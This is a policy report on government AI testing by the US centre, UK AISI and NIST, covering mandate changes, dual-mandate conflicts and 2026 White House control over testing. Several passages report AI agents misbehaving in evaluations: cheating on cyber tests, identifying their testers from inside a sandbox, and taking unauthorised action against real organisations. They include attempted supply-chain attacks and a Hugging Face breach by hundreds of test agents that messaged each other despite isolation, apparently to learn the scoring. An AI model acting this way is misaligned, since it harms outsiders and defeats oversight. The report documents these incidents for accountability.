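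The complaint about private benchmarks is fair, but V4 Pro's results suggest that keeping the questions secret matters. Publishing a sample of questions, or letting a second institute run the test, would partly address the complaint without making the whole test public.

The centre's later work is the best evidence against the charge of bias. In 2025 it reported that an American model was cheaper to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, by as much as 53%. It also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it was released.

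It also took care to get good results from GLM-5.2. It used the settings recommended by the developer, Z.ai, and reproduced Z.ai's own scores on two tests to rule out a faulty installation. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who wanted the model to fail could have left it out.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, estimating that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The US centre had judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities equal to those of an American model four months older.

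This makes it unlikely that the centre distorted its measurements, but it doesn't address the complaint about what the centre chooses to publish. Its main public evaluations from September 2025 to July 2026 all assessed Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. During that time it also tested unreleased American models but kept the results private, so readers could learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones.

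Lutnick warned against foreign AI in general, but the report covered only one Chinese company, so a buyer can accept the measurements without accepting his conclusion.

### British cyber tests and the accident of 2026

UK AISI has regularly published results for named American models. Much of this work uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

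In spring 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had improved significantly on such simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of them. By July four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, and the two best had succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts.

That month the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. On average it reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

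The institutes published these results a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before its weights were due for release, so defenders had some warning.

The joint report also shows that AI testing is far less precise than older measurement work. It reported a score of 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. Two weeks earlier, the US centre had reported 21.4%, with a stated uncertainty of 0.9 points. The difference doesn't affect the conclusions, but a measurement laboratory would want to know its cause.

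Models can also undermine the tests. In April 2026 UK AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite being confined to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. In July the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect a model's skill at getting around the test.

In August the institute disclosed that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that the institute changed its testing procedures as a result. In October the institute described new security measures and examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through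 software or services they rely on.

The institute had also found a way to measure the problem. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did. Buyers and governments need to know this, and a developer would be reluctant to publicise it. But the accident counts heavily against the institute, because a public body set up to reduce AI risks had exposed outsiders to one.

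### DualChem and NIST's new platform

Scale AI wrote the questions for DualChem, the October 2026 chemistry test, under a cooperative research agreement with the US centre, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic and could be asked for good or bad purposes, whereas earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests.

Contrary to what Scale's researchers expected, the models they tested did not refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. The models' assessments of how serious a question was also varied widely compared with those of experts, according to FedScoop. This suggests that developers need to improve how their models assess requests, as well as how often they refuse. No developer had announced a change because of DualChem when Scale published it, and the test is not a standard.

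The project is evidence for public funding but not for a large government laboratory, because a company could write the questions once the government had contributed its knowledge of the risks. Scale, which sells evaluation services and would benefit from the work, has offered to build similar tests in other subjects. The government would still need enough experts to tell a good test from a bad one.

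NIST took another approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. Outside organisations submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on data they haven't seen. NIST (2026) plans to publish a ranking with each model's name, score and margin of error. It hopes to eventually offer hundreds of tests and handle sensitive but unclassified government data.

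AITE resembles NIST's face recognition tests and the testbed that Anthropic proposed in 2023. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory manages it, separately from the US centre. Its first tasks, listed in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, are three kinds of image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and have little to do with catastrophic risks. The platform opened with results from one model, so buyers cannot yet use it to compare models. Companies can decline to take part, as they could in the face recognition tests.

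### Evidence of fixes and standards

The best-supported claims that testing changed a product are about safeguards. In September 2025, UK AISI described its continuing work with Anthropic and OpenAI to make their models more secure. The institute also helped developers find and reduce critical vulnerabilities before release, according to a Longterm Wiki summary of the institute's 2025 review.

These are mostly testers' accounts of their own success, and the wiki summary is second-hand. They don't show how many of the faults the developers would have found anyway. A better record would show how many faults the testers reported, how serious they were, and how many the developers fixed before release. The institutes could publish these totals without explaining how to exploit any weakness.

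In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated method of getting past the safeguards of the best-defended systems. Such work can be valuable even when safeguards remain imperfect, because a developer that learns of a weakness before criminals do can strengthen its defences. The finding is also a reason not to treat one successful round of fixes as permanent.

None of the evaluations described here has produced a formal standard. NIST's closest documents to one are drafts, including its guides to automated benchmarks and to measuring uplift. Another draft, NIST AI 200-2, describes four stages for designing an evaluation to suit an organisation's own needs, but sets no minimum score. Comments on it are due by 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

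Federal purchasing could make some of these methods binding, as it did with NIST's security controls. Edwards reports that in March 2026 the US centre and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, began working together on ways to evaluate AI systems.

The most widely useful shared tool so far may be Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI, an institute in a British ministry, released in April 2024. Anyone can use it. The US centre, part of a standards agency, used Inspect to test V4 Pro and rebuilt ExploitBench in it, with no standards committee involved.

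### The standards agency and the ministry compared

UK AISI publishes far more than the US centre. Its website lists about 40 posts from February to late October 2026, although some only announce partnerships or grants. In the same period, the US centre published draft guidance and three evaluations of Chinese models, one of them with UK AISI. UK AISI has at least three times as many staff, so one would expect it to publish much more. The 2026 halt in US publication makes the two even harder to compare.

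The United States and Britain are open about their testing in different ways. The American reports give scores, margins of error and test settings in enough detail for a specialist to challenge the results. Britain has released more of its software, published unfavourable results for leading American models, and disclosed the accident in its own tests. Both countries keep some test material private.

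The British institute covers more subjects than the US centre. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, it has studied political persuasion, flattery by chatbots, child sexual abuse material and the effect of AI on workers' productivity. In December 2025 the journal *Science* published the institute's research on how AI models persuade people. The US centre concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on comparisons with foreign models, in line with its current task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

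The hosts probably do not explain these differences, because the American centre's testing changed focus while the centre remained part of NIST. In 2024 it published joint tests of two American models, and from September 2025 its main public evaluations were of Chinese ones.

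## From safety to security and innovation: how the mandates changed from 2025

The US centre's host doesn't explain the change of focus, but the centre's mandate can partly explain it. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed "safety" from their institutes' names and revised their instructions. The institutes' duties changed less than their names, but some of the changes affect whom they serve.

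### Britain's new name, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

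Kyle gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and told it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from". He kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks. He also wrote that harm might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users, so the institute kept its interest in loss of control under the new name.

The institute no longer worked on bias, and Kyle said it would not focus on freedom of speech either. His department would cover both through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways to reduce discrimination by AI. But supporting such remedies does not replace testing frontier models for bias, and the institute was the part of government with access to those models.

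Kyle insisted in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, its chair, added that the focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth's claim was only partly true, since the ministry's 2023 plan for the institute had included bias, manipulation and damage to democracy. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

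The institute has since studied political persuasion and flattery by chatbots, so it has not stopped researching social harms altogether. But a study of whether a model treats job applicants unfairly would be harder to justify under Kyle's letter.

Kyle also hoped the institute would help the economy by raising public confidence in AI and so encouraging people to use it. In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. A separate unit had negotiated the agreement, but the government was now seeking to work with a company whose models its institute tested. Kyle's answer to anyone who saw a conflict, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), was that the government could not get the economic benefits of AI without reducing its risks.

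### The American statement of June 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, and the American institute's priorities soon began to change. Its staff were told to put reducing "ideological bias" first, according to a Wired report cited in Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

The AI Safety Institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name, citing two sources. One had seen a draft announcement that left most of the institute's responsibilities in place. Two days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the institute as a place where companies could find out whether a model was safe. "And we're not going to regulate it," he added, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute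 Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation five days after the Axios report, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He promised that "these standards" would no longer limit innovators and that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), of Harvard's Kennedy School, found this language somewhat contradictory. The institute's guidelines had been voluntary, so they had placed few limits on innovators.

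The purpose of the work changed most. In the Department of Commerce's account of the institute's 2024 vision, beneficial AI depended on safety and safety depended on science. Gina Raimondo, Lutnick's predecessor, also wanted societies that upheld human rights to write the rules for AI. In 2025 Lutnick instead set out to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and his list of duties didn't mention rights or the science of safety.

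The centre kept most of the institute's practical work. It would still write guidelines, help industry develop voluntary standards, make agreements with developers and test models for dangerous capabilities. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less the same. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had campaigned for the institute, agreed in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the core mission would continue.

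Lutnick directed the tests towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording suits a measurement agency and addresses the concerns of the NIST scientists who disliked studying hypothetical risks. It could also stop the centre from testing for a danger until someone has shown that it exists, which may be too late. A testing body needs some freedom to look for undemonstrated problems. In practice the centre kept some of that freedom and, for instance, researched how AI agents cheat on evaluations.

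Lutnick also gave the centre duties that serve American interests more directly. It would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, look for foreign influence and hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems, and track international competition. Abroad, it would "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and help ensure American dominance of AI standards.

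The duty to oppose foreign regulation is the hardest to combine with neutral testing. A centre that has to persuade other governments not to regulate American models has an interest in those models doing well in its own tests. It can still measure them honestly, but its mandate gives it a reason to withhold bad results.

The neglect of social harms began before Trump changed the institute's mandate. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls a NIST workshop in November 2023, when the institute was just starting, where she asked for every planned working group to deal with bias and discrimination. NIST did not act on her request, and it later turned the proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security. Oduro argues that civil society groups had struggled for attention under Biden too, but the 2025 statement made industry the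 centre's main partner.

### The Action Plan and "Super Intelligence"

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the centre some tasks that would have suited the old safety institute. The centre was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, help other agencies do their own testing, and work with the Pentagon's research agency on ways to understand and control AI systems.

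The plan also gave NIST a larger part in dealing with accidents, a protective duty that the administration added a month after removing "safety" from the centre's name. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides by one researcher from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and one from the centre, describes the task as working with industry to include AI in incident standards and response frameworks. The centre later published key practices for incidents that happen while developers train or test a model.

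The plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also directed the centre to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions. Bias remained on the agenda, but the word now mostly meant political slant. A hospital could not use a test of a model's views on Taiwan to find out whether the model gives worse advice to Black patients.

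The change of name in autumn 2026 was less substantive. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces it to July 2025, when Trump said he disliked calling anything "artificial". After asking his followers to vote on alternatives, Trump announced "Super Intelligence" at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later, he ordered agencies to adopt it. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that predates the order, used the new term by the next day.

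In late November, NIST's page for the renamed centre listed the same six duties as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The other changes were minor. For example, the page referred generally to NIST staff where Lutnick had named a particular laboratory. The centre's title now put "Innovation" before "Standards", but NIST had added no task to reflect the change.

The new term, "super intelligence", still makes neutral description harder. Trump's order justified the term by citing the technology's "promise" and "potential". A laboratory must now use it even when reporting that a model scored poorly.

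The main changes were:

| Duty | US institute, 2023–24 | US centre since June 2025 | UK institute since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Included | Kept, as "demonstrable risks" | Kept |
| Loss of human control | Part of a broad safety aim | Not in the list of duties, but the Action Plan includes research on control | Kept |
| Bias and other social harms | In NIST's guidance | Not in the list of duties | Bias excluded, some other social research continues |
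| Criminal misuse | No separate duty | No separate duty | New team with the Home Office |
| Foreign models | No separate duty | Comparisons with "adversary" systems added | Tests of models from any source |
| Other governments | Cooperation on testing | Opposition to burdensome rules added | Cooperation with allies |
| Promotion of industry | Safety as a help to innovation | "Enhance" American innovation and dominate standards | Build confidence and increase use of AI |

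### Programmes to spread AI

One recent example of promotion is NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which aims for people to adopt agents with confidence and for the agents to work securely with one another. The same work can serve both safety and adoption. If an agent books a flight with its user's credit card, a standard way to prove whom it represents would let the airline accept the booking and reject an impostor. Without such a standard, the airline might refuse all agents or accept one sent by a thief.

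The agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, is more directly about adoption. It supports USAi, a platform where agencies can try and compare AI tools. Smith (2026) reports in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that the centre will supply ways to measure a tool's security, reliability and suitability for an agency's work. It will also help write guidelines for checking AI tools before agencies use them, and provide tools for measuring their performance afterwards.

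These checks can protect the public, because an unreliable tool may lead a federal agency to wrongly refuse someone a benefit. They can also lead an agency to reject a product, but Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, described the agreement as a way to help agencies adopt AI. If NIST judges the programme by how many tools agencies adopt, its staff will have less reason to recommend against one.

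NIST has also put $20 million into two AI centres run by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government. One works on manufacturing and the other on protecting critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. MITRE's president, Mark Peters, said they would speed up the adoption of trustworthy AI and ensure American "technological and marketplace dominance". NIST (2026) announced in August that the centres would also carry out two of its projects for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI.

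The award to MITRE is twice the $10 million a year that AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports for the US centre. The comparison is rough because one is a single award and the other an annual budget, but it shows that promotion can attract money that testing doesn't. Work that NIST describes as adoption can also protect the public from dangerous models, for example by improving a water company's defences.

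The consortium that NIST set up under Biden was for AI safety. In 2026 NIST announced that a consortium would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", with all six of its task groups working on measurement and evaluation. Much of the measurement could be the same for either purpose, but the consortium's leaders would have different reasons for choosing what to measure first.

### Does promotion weaken testing?

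Supporters of a combined mandate argue that people won't rely on a technology they don't trust, and that trust requires sound measurement. Officials under both Biden and Trump have made this argument, as have ministers in Britain and Japan. Companies also benefit from finding a weakness before a customer does. On this view, an agency that wants American AI to succeed has good reason to test it well.

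Critics reply that honest testing causes problems immediately and brings benefits only later. A bad result can delay a release, lower a company's share price or give foreign regulators an argument. The agency may therefore choose easier tests, delay its report or describe the problem more mildly. AP reported that some critics feared the US centre's results could be softened in deference to industry.

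The argument about trust depends on bad results becoming public. Suppose a tester examines ten models and finds the two that have a serious fault. If it always publishes, the eight models with clean reports have no known fault. If it hides one of the bad results, nine models look clean and one of those nine is faulty. If it hides both, buyers learn nothing from a clean report, because one model in five is faulty, the same share as before the tests. Once buyers suspect that the tester hides bad results, even accurate clean reports lose their value.

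So good testing serves both promotion and protection in the long run, as long as the agency can resist pressure in the short run. NIST has managed this before. In 2019, when federal law already required it to help industry, it published the unequal error rates of face recognition systems and named the developers. This is evidence against the claim that any duty to help industry corrupts measurement. But face recognition was a smaller business than AI is now, and NIST did not have to defend it against foreign regulation.

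It is harder to tell why the centre has recently published mainly on Chinese models. The centre may be protecting its own country's companies, but developers also have ordinary reasons to keep unreleased products confidential.

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes the 2026 halt in publication to officials who wanted security to play a larger part in evaluation, so it isn't clear that a wish to promote AI caused it. The article also reports that OpenAI urged officials to preserve the centre's power, while the White House adviser David Sacks warned that excessive testing could slow the release of models.

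### Three agencies that promoted and protected

The United States has tried dual mandates in more dangerous industries. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from accidents. In 1957 the commission published a study of the damage that a severe reactor accident could do. In the mid-1960s it had scientists update the study for larger reactors, and they found that the consequences could be much worse. The commission did not publish the results, which became public only in 1973.

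By then the commission also faced public hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work, and some of its own experts had doubts. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency the development of nuclear power.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had duties to promote civil aviation and to keep it safe. In 1972 a badly latched cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Canada, and the pilots managed to land. The FAA could have ordered repairs but let the manufacturer make changes voluntarily. Two years later the same kind of failure brought down a DC-10 near Paris and killed all 346 people on board.

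Congress changed the FAA's mandate only in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. It removed the word "promoting" from the agency's aims for civil aviation and made safety and security the highest priorities. But it kept the agency's duty to encourage and develop the industry, and the legislators who agreed on the final text did not intend to change how the FAA worked. They were mainly responding to public concern about a conflict of interest.

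The FAA still relied heavily on manufacturers. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, an arrangement that a congressional inquiry criticised after two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. Taking promotion out of a mandate does not give an agency its own experts, and without enough of them it may have to trust the company it is checking.

The Minerals Management Service, founded in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated safety on the rigs. More drilling brought in more money, and safety checks could slow drilling. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that employees in the service's royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with company staff.

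In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused a major oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The following month the Interior Secretary ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, and responsibility for leasing, safety and revenue was eventually divided among three separate bodies. The agency's main conflict was between revenue and safety, so its history is a better warning about how to measure success than about having the word "innovation" in a title.

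These cases make dual mandates look worse than they may be on average, because people remember agencies that failed. The Department of Agriculture, for example, still both promotes farm products and inspects meat. The effect of the mandate is also hard to separate from the effects of small budgets, weak leadership and companies that know more than their inspectors. Still, the cases show how an agency can fail without anyone ordering it to lie, for instance by leaving a study unpublished or accepting a voluntary fix.

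### How far the comparison applies to NIST

All three agencies were regulators that could refuse a licence, order a repair or stop an operation, so their leniency let dangerous equipment stay in use. NIST has no such power over AI models. If its centre softens a report, it hasn't approved the model, and the developer could have released it without any report.

That reduces the possible harm but doesn't remove it. Buyers may treat a mild report as reassurance, and other agencies may rely on it when they decide whether to act. If the centre is the only outside body to have tested an unreleased model, nobody else can correct it.

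A tester without legal power can also be more vulnerable to pressure. The FAA could order aircraft grounded even if the manufacturer objected, but the US centre needs developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. That would give it a reason to please companies even if its mandate didn't mention innovation, and a university or a British ministry in the same position would have the same reason.

The closest parallel is the nuclear study that the Atomic Energy Commission left unpublished. The commission didn't need its licensing powers to withhold a measurement, so a body that can only measure could do the same. The DC-10 is a weaker parallel because the FAA had an alternative to a voluntary fix and the US centre does not.

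### A dangerous result before release

An American company might give the US centre its next model 30 days before release. Trump encouraged this period of early access for the government and some operators of critical infrastructure in a June 2026 order, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

The testers run the model without safeguards, and it completes a simulated attack on an electricity company in six of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. They then turn the safeguards on, and the model refuses 95% of requests to help with the attack. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting help at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

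An agency can soften this result without falsifying it. One keen to promote AI could report that the safeguards stopped 95% of requests, while one concerned mainly with protection could report that a persistent attacker would probably get through. Both statements are correct, but a company's customers would react to them very differently.

Under the 2024 American vision, the centre's first duty would be to public safety. It would tell the developer about a problem, help find a remedy and use the experience to improve its guidance. It could advise a delay on safety grounds alone, but could not require one.

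The attack is clearly within the scope of the current American mandate, which lists cyber risks among demonstrable dangers. The centre would tell the developer and share the result with defence, energy and intelligence agencies. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements adds two aims, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities. Neither aim requires the centre to warn the public or recommend a delay.

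The centre's duties then start to conflict. As industry's main point of contact, it would want to keep the company's trust. Its duty to oppose burdensome foreign rules would also give it a reason not to publish a result that a European regulator could quote. Security agencies might also want the result kept secret, either to give defenders time to prepare or to use the capability themselves.

Trump's order does not establish whether innovation or security comes first. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he refused to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation but accepted that advanced AI raises new national security concerns. The resulting policy is to promote "AI innovation and security" together (Federal Register, 2026). Both aims can be met if the developer can fix the safeguards within 30 days. If the repair takes 60 days, someone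 has to decide whether to delay the release.

Early access for infrastructure operators could still do some good. An electricity company that has the model for 30 days can use it to find and repair its own weak points before criminals get access to it. But the operators would need skilled staff and enough warning, and a small water company may have neither.

British testers would have similar duties in such a case. Kyle's letter covers cyberattacks and directs the institute to build evidence that helps policymakers keep the country safe. The institute would tell the developer and the government, and ministers would decide what to do. The institute has no duty to help American companies dominate a market, but it too needs their cooperation, and its minister wants their investment.

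The mandates would differ more if the finding were different. If the testers discovered that the model gave worse medical advice to Black patients, neither institute's current mandate would clearly require it to investigate further. If they found the dangerous cyber capability in a Chinese model, the American mandate would give the centre an additional reason to study it and no commercial reason to protect the company.

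The institutes could make themselves harder to pressure by deciding, before they test a model, how they will report the results. Software security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it. An AI institute could adopt a similar rule, publishing a short warning when the model is released and the technical details later. It could also decide in advance which figures to report, such as the chance of success after 20 attempts as well as after one.

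Under a rule like this, staff would not have to argue about each result with the company concerned. The company could still refuse to take part, and a minister could still overrule the institute, but either decision would be easier to notice because people would be expecting a report and could ask why it hadn't appeared.

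## Who controls government testing: the standards agency, the security agencies and the White House in 2026

In 2026 the White House took over decisions about the US centre from the Commerce Department and NIST. It pushed out a director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, and put security agencies in charge of a new classified test. The centre stayed inside NIST throughout, so the year is a fair way to judge how well a standards agency can protect such a centre.

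### Two directors in four months

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He lasted four days, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

Accounts of the reason differ. The Wall Street Journal, in a story republished by Hindustan Times, reported that the White House had abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the White House's feud with Anthropic. The Washington Post's account, repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, is that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead.

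None of these accounts suggests that Burns did the job badly. Having someone who had just left Anthropic test its rivals raises an ordinary worry about conflict of interest. The ordinary remedy is to set conditions like those Ian Hogarth accepted in Britain, where he gave up his holdings in AI companies. Dismissing someone over a past employer does more damage, because most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a developer, and any developer can fall out with a president.

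Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called his departure abrupt, but a department official quoted by ExecutiveGov said everyone had understood the appointment as interim. If so, the only director that year who was meant to be permanent served only four days. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks. In November AP reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

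Around the time Burns left, Lutnick himself invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official. A host agency can do little to resist White House involvement that its own minister has requested.

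### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June he privately signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409.

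He gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

NIST has a minor part. The three bodies must consult it, through the Commerce Secretary, while they design the process. But the White House text does not include NIST among those the NSA's director should consult on the designation itself.

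The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's early release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government select these partners together. Trump specified that none of this should be read as a licensing requirement.

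The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, identifies three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. The briefing notes that agencies must pay for the work from existing appropriations. The US centre's earlier voluntary agreements also failed to cover every frontier developer, and they did not provide for publishing the results.

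Three days after the order, Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI. According to the Journal, its section on AI threats mentions security officials but not the centre. The memorandum also directs the NSA's own AI Security Center to work with industry to protect data centres and advanced AI.

Congress did not have to approve the transfer. No statute assigned the testing of frontier models to the centre, so the president could give much of that work to others without changing NIST's legal functions or moving any employees. The order's tests cover only cyber abilities, so biological and chemical risks remain with the centre.

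### The halt in publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, and to take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued testing models and briefing other agencies.

Rivalry seems to have played a part. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. Others saw the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted more control over testing. All of this comes from unnamed sources, though the White House did not deny it in the reply the Journal printed.

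The halt was partial. NIST published the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's institute appeared the same month. NIST also kept releasing draft guidance, including November's guide to measuring uplift. The halt mainly affected test results for named models, especially one kind. Khanna, citing press reports, objected that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's own Action Plan had asked for such evaluations.

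A Republican senator wrote to the White House on 26 June, before the August date AP gives for Congress's questions. The letter, Budd (2026), praised the NSA's expertise and supported its new role, but asked that the centre be free to publish its research "to the extent possible", because outside researchers build on it and businesses use it to avoid unsafe Chinese products. Khanna asked Lutnick for an explanation by 1 September of the halt, the two directors' departures and the deleted announcement.

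NIST's tradition of open publication was one of the main reasons for choosing it as a host. In June a few officials outside NIST suspended that tradition for its most newsworthy unit. They did not need to amend a law or issue a public order to do so.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11–13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In an investigation published in August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

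OpenAI did not know for roughly a week that its agents were responsible for the breach. Ten House members from both parties cited that delay in a September letter to their leaders, arguing that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* also reports that Senator Josh Hawley was leading an investigation of the breach.

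Others in Congress had written to the companies, though such a letter doesn't oblige a company to hand over its logs. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of colleagues in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security lapses. Both replied, and Casar judged both replies inadequate in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

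The attack happened during OpenAI's own testing. Under the June order, the government gets access shortly before a developer releases a model to its partners, so even a well-run review could come too late to prevent such an accident. Moving the testers from NIST to the NSA would not change that. Prevention would require rules for how companies test models internally, or at least inspections of that testing.

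### A framework that outsiders couldn't read

Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that only participating companies would see the details. Uninvited developers and allied governments could not find out what the framework contained.

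On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to ask for the administration's policy on restricting access to models. They were unhappy that the administration had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with officials. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* quotes their warning that a "black-box" process might drive customers to Chinese models. The Anthropic case also gives reason to doubt that "voluntary" reviews are fully voluntary, since a company may hesitate to refuse one if it knows that the government can restrict its product by other means.

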